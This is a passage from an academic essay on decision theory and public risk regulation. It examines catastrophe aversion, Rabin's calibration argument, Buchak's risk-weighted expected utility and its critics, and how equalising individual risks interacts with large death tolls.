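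The government can spread the cost of rebuilding a factory and supporting the victims' families among a million taxpayers, which makes risk neutrality reasonable for that part of a moderate accident. It cannot spread the deaths themselves this way, so the theorem gives no reason for or against weighing them in proportion to their number.

### The falling value of money

The taxpayers dislike large financial risks because money has falling marginal value, meaning each extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper could not. Bernoulli, too, used the logarithm of wealth. On that scale, a household with $400,000 loses 0.29 units of utility if it loses $100,000 and 1.39 units if it loses $300,000, so three times the loss is nearly five times as bad.

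A large financial loss can be more than proportionally worse than a small one, even if the analyst has recorded every dollar. If she compares risks by their expected dollar losses, she will underrate the risk of the larger loss. She will also underrate losses that fall on poor people, to whom a dollar matters more.

But Rabin (2000) shows in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that falling marginal value can't explain much caution about small amounts. He considers an expected-utility maximiser who turns down some modest 50–50 bet whatever her wealth, and works out which larger bets she must also turn down.

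| She always refuses an even chance to | So she also refuses an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any amount |
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any amount |

The first row shows why. If she refuses to risk $10 for $11, the next eleven dollars are worth no more to her than the last ten, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. She would refuse the same bet if she were richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh with each further $11. The 220th extra dollar is then worth at most about 3/20 as much as one of the last ten, and the 880th at most about 1/2,000. Together, all the dollars she could ever win are worth at most 110 times as much as one of the last ten. Losing $100 would outweigh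 all those gains, because dollars become more valuable as she gets poorer.

Many people refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse an even chance to lose $100 or gain $1 billion. Rabin concludes that something else must explain their caution, and suggests loss aversion. His argument doesn't require someone to refuse the bet at every level of wealth. If she turns down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she must turn down an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends similar arguments to many rivals of expected utility theory.

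None of this is an argument against caution about ruinous losses. Rabin himself thinks that falling marginal value probably explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks, and that expected utility theory adequately explains why they insure against them. Falling marginal value can plausibly justify caution in a town that might lose everything it owns, but not in an agency that places a premium on avoiding a $10,000 loss.

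### Which aversion the theory allows

Expected utility theory allows aversion to catastrophe if it comes from the shape of the utility function. A regulator may hold that the second death in an accident is worse than the first, provided she uses the same utility function for all her choices. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes this aversion to many deaths from an aversion to collective risks, in which one event decides the fate of a whole group and individuals have little control. She argues that the theory excludes the second aversion because it assigns utility only to outcomes, not to the way chance produces them. A defender could try to count the lack of control as part of the outcome, since people may suffer from it whether or not an accident happens. But if the regulator has counted everything people suffer and still dislikes a wider spread of possible death tolls, and her utility function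 doesn't explain the dislike, the theory doesn't allow it.

Under this theory, aversion to moderate accidents is also harder to justify than it first appears, because a complete outcome includes everyone else who dies that year. Suppose 40,000 people already die in accidents each year, and the regulator applies an exponent of 1.2 to the total. A 1 in 100 chance of another 100 deaths then weighs only 0.02% more than one certain extra death, and even a 1 in 100,000 chance of another 100,000 deaths weighs only about 17% more. If she instead applied the exponent to each accident separately, the 1 in 100 chance would weigh 2.5 times as much as the certain death.

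She could get the factor of 2.5 from a steeper curve, but she would face something like Rabin's problem. For the factor to hold at any existing total, a further death would have to become about five times as bad for every 100 people who had already died. After 1,000 deaths, one more would count about ten million times as much as the first. Aversion to an accident with 100 deaths therefore has to depend on the deaths happening together, not on the yearly total. Under the theory, she can describe outcomes finely enough to include whether deaths happen together, but she has no reason from the theory to think it matters.

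The utility curve for money is mostly a summary of follow-on consequences. A family that loses $10,000 cancels a holiday, and one that loses $300,000 may have to sell its home and take a child out of university. People give up the least important things first, just as Omega cancelled its least valuable research. Once the analyst has listed the loss of the holiday, the home and the degree, she has described the harms that the curve summarizes, and applying the curve to the dollars as well would count them twice. She still has to judge how much worse it is to lose a home than a holiday, and she cannot settle that by listing more consequences.

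The replacement claim is consistent with the falling marginal value of money if we measure losses by what happens to people rather than in dollars. Deaths are different because people don't value a life mainly for what it can buy. Further consequences, such as orphans, a closed school and an overwhelmed hospital, may explain why the hundredth death does more harm than the first. If the regulator has counted all of these and still gives the hundredth death extra weight, she is making a moral judgement that she has to defend separately.

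## Risk aversion as an attitude to chances

Under expected utility theory, a regulator can be averse to catastrophes only through the scores she gives to outcomes. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) describes someone choosing between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1 on her utility scale, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. The expected utilities are 0.99 and 1, so by that measure she should study music. Buchak objects that these numbers don't determine how to trade a high chance of something fairly good against a small chance of something much better. The student has only one life in which to try, and she can choose law without being wrong about the value of the careers or her chances in them.

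If that is right, a regulator could count every consequence of an accident, score each in proportion to the harm, and still reasonably prefer the option whose possible outcomes vary less. This is the strongest case that risk aversion can remain after a full analysis, because it doesn't depend on a consequence having been left out or on the hundredth death being worse than the first.

### The Allais choices

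The best-known evidence for such an attitude comes from two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version that Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley use in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), the prize depends on a random draw from 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
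| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Safe to Risky, but also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility scores for the three prizes can represent both preferences. Safe and Risky pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first eleven tickets matter. An expected-utility maximiser prefers Safe only if eleven tickets worth $1 million are better than ten worth $5 million and one worth nothing. The other choice turns on exactly the same eleven tickets, so she must also prefer the 11% chance. (People who don't are breaking the independence axiom.)

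People who make the Allais choices seem to do so because removing the last 1% chance of getting nothing matters more to them than cutting that chance from 90% to 89%. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites experiments by MacCrimmon (1968) in which about 40% of subjects made these choices. When MacCrimmon asked which of two prepared arguments was more logical, 80% in one experiment and 50% in another picked the argument for the Allais choices.

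The philosopher James Joyce has a less flattering explanation, which is that people come to treat the safe million as already theirs and then exaggerate how bad losing it would be. A small study by Oliver (2003), which used health outcomes instead of money, supports both accounts. Fourteen of his 38 subjects made the corresponding choices, and seven of those fourteen explained both answers. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three combined the two.

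### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function to the usual utilities and probabilities. If *x*₁ is an option's worst outcome and *x*ₙ its best, its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

where

- *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the utility of outcome *x*ᵢ;
- *p*ᵢ is the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better;
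- *r* is the risk function, which turns each probability into a weight. It never decreases, *r*(0) is 0 and *r*(1) is 1.

The sum starts from the utility she is sure of and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the sum is ordinary expected utility. If *r* bends upwards, as *p*² does, she gives improvements she might not get less weight than their probability, and Buchak calls her risk-avoidant.

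With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, Safe scores 1 and Risky scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The 11% chance scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and the 10% chance scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The rule therefore yields both Allais preferences.

Now suppose an analyst has traced every follow-on loss and included it in the totals. Option A has a 1 in 10 chance of a total loss of 10, and option B has a 1 in 100 chance of a total loss of 100. Utility is minus the loss, so every unit is equally bad. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the scores are:

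- A: −10 + 0.9² × 10 = −1.90;
- B: −100 + 0.99² × 100 = −1.99;
- a certain loss of 1: −1.

The expected loss is 1 in every case, yet the regulator ranks the certain loss first and the rare, large one last. With this risk function, the rule gives the average result of running an option twice and keeping the worse run. Two runs of B include at least one accident 1.99% of the time, so the average loss in the worse run is 1.99.

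The difference between A and B is small, because squaring the probabilities nearly doubles the weight of any rare loss, whatever its size. B is only 5% worse than A, whereas the power model with α at 1.2 makes it 58% worse. A regulator who wants a bigger difference needs a risk function that rises more steeply near certainty. With *r*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^0.8, A scores about −1.58 and B about −2.51, the same weights as in the power model. She could then keep Okrent and Griesmeyer's exponent for these options without saying that each additional death is worse than the last. But she would need a reason for choosing 0.8, just as they needed one for 1.2. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) develops broader versions of the rule, which give her more functions to choose from.

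### Writing the risk into the outcome

Richard Pettigrew objects that REU scores are bad estimates. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails, both on the same coin toss, each pay 100 if they win. Expected utility values each bet at 50, and REU with *p*² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the estimates of 50 and 6,250 for the estimates of 25. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that decision theory should rank options, not forecast how they will turn out. That seems a fair answer, but it means an agency that uses her rule should publish the expected loss separately, because a score such as −1.99 is not a prediction.

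Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, also argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out the method, which is to describe outcomes more finely. One scores "a loss of 100 as a result of option B" rather than "a loss of 100", and multiplies the ordinary utility by a factor that depends on the risk. For the loss under B, the factor is (1 − 0.99²)/0.01 = 1.99, so the loss scores −199. Its probability is 1%, so the ordinary expected utility is −1.99, the same as the REU.

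This seems to rescue the replacement claim as well. The accident itself accounts for 100 of the 199, and an analyst could add the other 99 to her list as a loss from having run the risk. But as the hidden loss *h*(*x*) showed, it is easy to explain any preference by inventing a consequence to fit it. If each outcome belongs to only one option and nothing limits the scores, an analyst can choose scores that produce any ranking. Pettigrew avoids this problem by deriving all the factors from a single risk function, and Buchak accepts that this answers the objection.

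Buchak's remaining objection is that the new scores don't correspond to anything recognisable. In one of her examples, prizes with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 get new scores of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best prize gets the lowest score. Subtracting 5 from every original utility changes no preferences, because a utility scale has no natural zero. But the new scores then become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best prize gets the highest.

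Option B has the same problem. If no accident scores 0, the whole extra loss of 99 occurs when the accident happens. If no accident scores 100 and the accident scores 0, there is no extra loss when the accident happens, and escaping it is worth 99 instead of 100. An analyst who wanted to list exposure to risk as a consequence could not tell from these scores whether the exposure harms the people who have the accident or those who escape it.

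The two philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how an outcome comes about. Buchak holds that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, so only the ends should have basic utilities. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* answers with a case from Bernard Williams, in which someone can reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner herself than to let a firing squad do it, though the prisoner dies either way. The case is persuasive about killing, but it doesn't show that the same holds for running a risk.

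According to Wolfgang Schwarz, John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under this rule, an analyst may count exposure to risk as part of an outcome only after deciding that it is rational to care about that exposure, which is the point in dispute. Schwarz rejects the rule because someone can prefer one outcome to another even when rationality requires indifference.

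### When the outcomes are gambles too

Expected utility theory lets an analyst replace an uncertain later consequence with its average utility. Buchak's rule has to be applied to complete outcomes, because averaging leaves out some of the risk. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that this requirement undermines the rule's most famous success. A million dollars isn't a complete outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money. Even Safe is therefore a gamble over how her life will go.

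They replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form *p*ˣ yields both Allais preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 yield both preferences, but then the winner must be almost perfectly certain that her life will be better with the million than without it.

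The same thing can happen to a regulator who uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² and must choose between a certain loss of 50 and a coin toss between no loss and a loss of 72. The certain loss scores −50 and the coin toss −54, so she accepts the certain loss. Her analyst then points out that an unrelated flood has an even chance of causing a further loss of 200, whatever she decides. Including the flood changes the scores to −200 for the certain loss and −195 for the coin toss, which reverses her decision, so she should now choose the coin toss.

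Buchak offers two replies. First, she argues that a bell curve misdescribes the effect of money, since a million dollars mostly makes the worst lives less likely. With lopsided curves and a smaller gap between the value of $5 million and that of $1 million, her rule yields the Allais preferences for standard deviations up to about 0.17. Second, she argues that people asked about the Allais choices treat the prizes as final, which is a natural way to read a thought experiment. Their reasoning is then sound for the choice they have in mind, even if the effects of real money are more complicated.

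The second reply defends the rule as an account of that reasoning, but it doesn't help a regulator, who can't assume that nothing else will happen. How much aversion she keeps depends on how large an accident is compared with everything else that is uncertain. In the earlier example of a country with 40,000 accidental deaths a year, chance alone gives the yearly total a standard deviation of about 200 if the deaths are independent. The table shows how many certain deaths each risk is equivalent to under *r*(*p*) = *p*², first by itself and then when added to that uncertain total.

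| Risk, each with one expected death | By itself | Added to the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths | 1.99 | 1.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Most of the aversion to a 100-death accident disappears, because a hundred deaths are well within normal year-to-year variation. The aversion to a disaster with 100,000 deaths is unaffected. So Thoma and Weisberg's argument is a strong objection to using the rule for ordinary industrial accidents, but a weak one where the possible disaster is far larger than all the other uncertainty.

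### Sure losses and unwelcome information

Other critics argue that people who follow Buchak's rule will make a series of choices that leaves them worse off for certain. In Joyce's example, Jacob values money in proportion to its amount and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². One bookie offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance happens. Another offers him 50 cents to take the other side of that bet. Accepting both would give him 40 cents whatever happens. But he values the bet at only 0.3² × $1, or 9 cents, and wants 51 cents to take the other side, so he refuses both if he considers each offer separately.

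Buchak replies that Jacob should not consider the two offers separately. If he knows both are coming, he will compare whole plans and accept both. If he doesn't know about the later offer, he never knowingly turns down free money. This seems a good answer, and no worse than telling the two agencies that lost a life by deciding separately to choose together, as an expected utility theorist would.

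Rachael Briggs raises a harder problem, about information. Suppose a woman can learn, before choosing between Safe and Risky, whether the winning ticket is number 11 or lower, and will receive a small payment for listening. If the number is higher, both options pay $1 million. If it is 11 or lower, Risky has ten chances in eleven of paying $5 million and scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, compared with 1 for Safe. She would then choose Risky, although she prefers Safe without the information. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information and the payment. She then gets $1 million, when she could have had $1 million plus the payment by listening and still choosing Safe.

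Buchak says the answer depends on whether a person can commit to a plan. If she can, she will listen and keep to Safe. If each later self decides afresh, the earlier self never had the better plan available, and nobody chose irrationally. But Buchak concedes that someone who accepts the rule can't both treat her later choices as fixed by her later preferences and hold that norms of rationality apply to her over time.

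A safety agency faces this problem in practice because successors make its later decisions. Under expected utility theory, the regulator choosing between the leak and the flood would never have good reason to refuse a free study, but under Buchak's rule she might, because of what the next regulator would do with the results. This is awkward for anyone who wants a fuller analysis of consequences, unless the agency can legally bind its successors.

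### The long run and choices for other people

Repetition weakens the rule's effect. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², someone offered either $4 or a coin toss for $10 takes the $4, because the coin toss scores 2.5. If she must instead choose between a hundred payments of $4 and a hundred coin tosses, she takes the coin tosses, which together score about 472, compared with 400. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, develops this into a general objection. On common assumptions, rational people judge whole courses of action over time, and Buchak's rule then favours approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. Dropping those assumptions would preserve the difference between the two theories, but Thoma argues that the rule could then no longer be understood as describing a steady attitude to risk. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that long-run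 arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion.

For catastrophes, the answer depends on how many years are considered together. Suppose the regulator faces option A or option B every year for a century and applies *r*(*p*) = *p*² to the total loss. The expected total is 100 either way, but A now counts as a loss of about 117 and B as about 152. Looking at the whole century therefore makes her less averse to both options, but it widens the gap between them from 5% to 30% because A's more frequent accidents average out better. Over 10,000 years the gap falls to about 4%, but no regulator can plan that far ahead. Buchak likewise says that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice is a single gamble with very large differences between outcomes.

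Buchak also addresses whose attitude to risk a regulator should adopt. She holds that many attitudes are reasonable, but not all. For example, someone with a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician would be too cautious if she still chose law. When we decide for people whose attitudes we don't know, Buchak thinks we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She concludes that we should accept costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

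This principle supports caution but doesn't clearly support catastrophe aversion. As in Linnerooth-Buyer's two groups, each person faces the same gamble whether the risks are separate or come from a single accident. A very cautious resident will want the same extra protection in either case. To rank the single accident as worse, the regulator has to apply a risk function to the total number of deaths, and she can't derive that function from residents' attitudes to their own survival.

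### Chances as things people want

Stefánsson and Bradley agree that a dislike of risk need not come from how a person values the prizes, but they see no need for a separate risk function. In *What is Risk Aversion?* they treat chances as things people can want or not want, like money or health. A woman might value every dollar equally and still want a half chance of $100 less than she wants $50, because the value she places on a chance of winning is not proportional to its probability.

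Orthodox decision theory rules out caring about chances in themselves, because it assumes that a lottery is exactly as desirable as the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this assumption amounts to the claim that people who know whether something happened shouldn't care how likely it was. They deny that rationality requires this, because it is a judgement about what is worth wanting, and decision theorists usually take rationality to require only that a person's desires be consistent.

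They also think Buchak misdescribes the psychology of risk aversion. She holds that a risk function expresses how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. They reply that people who dislike risk buy insurance and turn down bets, and so try to change the world to suit themselves, as people do when they have a desire. This criticism seems right, but someone could accept it and still use Buchak's formula.

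The theories differ over unknown risks. Suppose one plant has a known 1 in 100 chance of an accident, and another is equally likely to have no chance or a 1 in 50 chance. If the regulator is equally confident of an accident at either, Buchak's rule treats the plants alike. On Stefánsson and Bradley's view, she can prefer the known risk if she thinks a 1 in 50 chance is more than twice as bad as a 1 in 100 chance. They give the same explanation for why people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails.

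### Whether exposure to risk is a consequence

If people can want or not want chances, an analyst might count exposure to a bad chance as a harm. Suppose a plant exposes a town to option B for a year, nobody in the town knows, and no accident happens. Nobody loses sleep or spends money on precautions, so there are no fear-days or other ordinary harms to count.

If the analyst says that nothing bad happened to the town, exposure doesn't count as a consequence. A regulator who would still rather accept a certain loss of 1 than option B then has an aversion that no list of consequences can replace. Defenders of the replacement claim would have to show that she is irrational. The objections to Buchak's rule show that her attitude has drawbacks, but they don't quite show that it is irrational.

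If the analyst says that the exposure was itself bad, she can enter it as a harm and calculate expected losses as before. But this is not the replacement that Maes and Faber had in mind. Follow-on consequences come after an accident, whereas the town was exposed before any accident and would have been exposed without one. The analyst can use repair bills, traffic figures and company accounts to find out what an accident led to, but not how bad it was to be at risk. She would have to infer a figure for that harm from the regulator's own choices or defend it as a moral judgement. The figure would also be large. If the loss under option B is 100 deaths, then at $8 million a death the rule with *p*² puts the exposure alone at about $7.9 million a year, nearly as much as the expected deaths.

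## Many deaths at once and the fair distribution of risk

Some people think the way deaths are grouped matters morally, even if it makes no difference to anything that happens later. They may hold that a hundred deaths in one accident are worse than a hundred separate deaths, or that a risk is fairer when everyone exposed to it lives or dies together. One way to test such views is to take a case where the grouping seems to matter, change the later consequences and see whether the verdict changes.

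### Leaders, families and nations

The US President and Vice President fly separately so that a single crash can't leave the government without both of them. Since this doesn't change the expected number of deaths, the rule makes sense only if losing both leaders would do more than twice as much harm as losing one. It probably would, because either leader can keep the government running without the other. Hardly anyone would ask two retired senators to take separate planes, although their deaths would count just as much. Disruption to the government therefore seems to fully explain why the two leaders should fly separately.

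For a family, similar reasoning leads to the opposite advice. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they all take the same plane, there is a 3 in 4 chance that everyone survives and a 1 in 4 chance that everyone dies. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying either way, but flying together leaves nobody in the family bereaved. Schelling therefore thought society should encourage them to fly together, although this is the more catastrophic option.

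His verdict also depends on who is left behind. Like the President and Vice President, parents who leave young children at home have a reason to fly separately, because if one parent dies, the other can still bring up the children.

Follow-on consequences explain less of Sunstein's judgment that a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths deserves priority over 200 certain deaths. If two-thirds of Americans died, the rest would lose doctors, farmers and a working government, and many of them would probably die too. But even if all the remaining 100 million or so died, the expected toll would rise only from 200 to 300, so the risk would count 1.5 times as much as the certain deaths. Anyone who wants to give it ten times the weight has to add other losses, such as deaths abroad or the end of a country's culture, or claim that mass death is worse in itself.

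Testing that last claim requires a case where the aftermath is the same whatever happens. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die, or he can let all four aboard, which gives the lifeboat an even chance of sinking with everyone in it. Each passenger has a 1 in 2 chance of survival either way.

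If the passengers are strangers to one another and nobody on shore depends on them, follow-on consequences give the skipper little reason to prefer either plan. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would draw lots, someone who wants people to share the same fate would let everyone aboard, and someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would be indifferent. All three answers seem reasonable, so when both plans have the same aftermath, any remaining intuition is weak and doesn't clearly favour aversion to catastrophe.

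### Extinction and future generations

Human extinction would have few of the usual follow-on consequences, because nobody would be left to grieve, lose trust in officials or demand stricter rules. But it would also prevent all future births. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with 100 million births a year, that would be 100 billion lives.

The American judge Richard Posner estimated the monetary cost of human extinction in the year 2100. Rheinberger and Treich report that he assumed a population of 12 billion and valued each life at $28 million, a high figure meant to reflect the horror of extinction. The total was $336 quadrillion, which others have called much too small.

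Raising the price put on each life does not account for the descendants that survivors of a disaster could have. If every life has the same price, a disaster that killed 11.9 billion people and left 100 million alive would cost over 99% as much as extinction. The power model has the same fault. With α at 1.2, extinction comes out only about 1% worse than the disaster with survivors.

Counting future generations makes the difference between the two disasters enormous without any need for catastrophe aversion. A risk-neutral analyst can multiply 100 billion lost lives by the chance of extinction, as she would with any other follow-on loss. She must, however, judge that preventing people from existing is a loss, which some philosophers deny because there is nobody to suffer it. Extinction is therefore a good reason to extend the analysis further into the future, but it does not support an aversion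 factor for industrial accidents.

### Why equal risks can mean larger death tolls

It seems unfair for a few people to bear most of a danger, and in experiments many people prefer to give everyone an equal chance. But Keeney proved that when individual risks are independent, making them more equal while keeping the expected number of deaths the same always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. His proof is in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the article that Hammerton and colleagues answered with their survey.

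An example from *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows why. One person has a 3 in 4 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance. A new policy gives each of them a 1 in 2 chance.

| Individual risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |

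The expected number of deaths is one in both rows, but the fairer policy raises both the chance that both people die and the chance that neither does. In general, if the two risks are *p*₁ and a smaller *p*₂, moving δ from the first person to the second changes the chance that both die from *p*₁*p*₂ to (*p*₁ − δ)(*p*₂ + δ). The increase is δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − δ), which is positive for any transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it.

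Linnerooth-Buyer illustrates the conflict with a group of 1,000 people. If two of them each have a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the rest are safe, at most two can die. If the risk is instead spread equally, so that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected toll is still one, but there is about an 8% chance of three or more deaths. Keeney concluded that a utility function based only on the number of deaths can't favour both equal risks and smaller catastrophes.

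This doesn't show that wanting both is irrational. A regulator can value equal risks as a goal separate from reducing deaths, and then decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish two kinds of fairness she might consider. Ex ante equity concerns the process that exposes people to danger, and ex post equity concerns who dies.

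She would also seldom have to give up much. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people each have a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying, and the other half are safe. Giving everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance raises the variance of the death toll only from 0.998 to 0.999. By contrast, if a single accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 people, the variance is 999. Similarly, giving the islanders equal doses of serum was much fairer and hardly increased the spread. Large death tolls come mostly from shared causes, which Keeney's theorem leaves out by assuming that deaths are independent.

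### When people's risks are linked

Bernard and colleagues extended the theorem to risks that depend on one another. In one example, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and a policy gives each a risk of 3/8. The policy's effect on the death toll depends on how the new risks are linked.

| Situation | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
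| Equal risks, never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Equal risks, sometimes die together | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Equal risks, always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

The second row is both fairer and less catastrophic than the first. Two workers could get a similar result by taking turns in a dangerous tunnel, so that no single accident could kill them both. If they always went in together, their risks would still be equal, but the result would resemble the last row.

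How often the two die together depends on the correlation between their risks, which is 0 if the risks are independent and negative if one person tends to survive when the other dies. In this example, equalising the risks makes the distribution more catastrophic if the correlation afterwards is above about −0.07. Bernard and colleagues prove that Keeney's result holds for any two people as long as the correlation doesn't fall. For larger groups, whether it holds depends on how the policy changes the links between everyone's risks.

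Some policies might make risks both more equal and more closely linked. Better navigation systems in cars could reduce the differences between good and bad drivers, but a fault in the shared software could make all the cars crash on the same day. In other cases, making risks more equal has no effect on the death toll. Gajdos and colleagues imagine a hurricane that may destroy one of two equally large cities. Suppose each city has a 5% chance of being destroyed, and the government can either protect one completely or halve the risk to both. Either way, there is a 5% chance of losing a city, but halving both risks is fairer.

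### Diamond's coin toss

Economists compare such situations with social welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's wellbeing into a single score. Rheinberger and Treich test several of them on an example that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. In a society of two people, Ann and Bob, a coin toss decides who lives.

| Situation | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both live | Both die |
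| B | Only Ann lives | Only Bob lives |
| C | Only Ann lives | Only Ann lives |

The expected number of deaths is one in every situation. A is the most catastrophic, and C is unfair to Bob, who has no chance at all. If living has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, the main rules work as follows:

- A utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility and averages the total over the two tosses.
- An ex ante prioritarian rule gives priority to people with poor prospects. It works out each person's expected utility and applies a concave function, such as the square root, before adding.
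- An ex post prioritarian rule gives priority to people who actually end up badly off. It applies the concave function to each person's utility after the toss, then adds and averages.
- A transformed rule averages the ex post prioritarian scores of everyone in each outcome, then applies a second function before averaging over the tosses. If this second function bends downwards the rule is averse to catastrophes, and if it bends upwards the rule accepts them.

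Marc Fleurbaey proposed a transformed rule whose second function reverses the first. The rule replaces each outcome with the utility level that everyone would need to have for the result to be equally good. When one person lives and the other dies, the average of the square roots is 0.5, which is the square root of 0.25, so the outcome is as good as both having a utility of 0.25. When both live, the level is 1.

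Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rule with a parameter ε, which scores each outcome as

[1 − (1 − ε*u*₁)(1 − ε*u*₂)…]/ε

and then averages over the tosses. With ε at 0.2, the first survivor adds 1 to the score and the second adds only 0.8. A positive ε makes the rule catastrophe-averse and a negative one makes it catastrophe-accepting.

The table gives the scores with the square root as the concave function. A higher score is better within a row, but scores in different rows cannot be compared.

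| Rule | A | B | C | Attitude to catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Transformed, second function also a square root | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Averse |
| Fleurbaey | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Accepting |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | Averse |

The three most common rules are neutral. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the leading economic models of climate change are utilitarian and therefore neutral too. Only the ex ante prioritarian rule ranks an option lower for leaving Bob without a chance. The rules that respond to catastrophes rank B and C as equal, so a regulator who adopted one of them would need a separate reason to draw lots.

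Bommier and Zuber's rule also affects how much later generations count. Gajdos and colleagues note that the two economists used catastrophe avoidance to justify social discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits further in the future. Suppose one generation will certainly live and a second has an even chance of existing. With ε at 0.2, a small benefit to the first generation has a weight of 1 if the second never exists and 0.8 if it does, which averages 0.9. A small benefit to the second, if it exists, has a weight of 0.8. A catastrophe-averse planner therefore favours the earlier generation even after allowing for the chance of extinction.

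### People whom the choice doesn't affect

Many scholars object that rules that respond to catastrophes let the fates of people unaffected by a decision influence it. In both A and B, Ann lives on heads and dies on tails. Only Bob's fate differs. He dies on heads in one and on tails in the other, and because the coin is fair, his risk is the same in both. If Ann's fate shouldn't influence a choice that makes no difference to her, A and B must be equally good. The objection therefore applies to every rule that ranks one above the other, whether the rule is averse to catastrophe or accepting of it.

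A defender can reply that it matters whether Ann and Bob die on the same toss. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept when the unaffected people are in no danger. Suppose rescuers can either save one of two trapped miners for certain or try a method with a 30% chance of saving both and a 70% chance of saving neither. If we apply Fleurbaey's rule only to the miners, again with the square root, the certain rescue scores 0.25 and the gamble 0.30, so the rescuers should gamble. If we also include two colleagues who are safe at home, the certain rescue scores 0.56 and the gamble 0.48, so the rescuers should save one miner for certain. With 98 people safe at home, the gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 49.7%, which is close to the utilitarian threshold of 50%.

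Bommier and Zuber's rule avoids this problem, because adding someone whose fate is certain never changes its ranking. But Ann's fate can still affect the choice between A and B.

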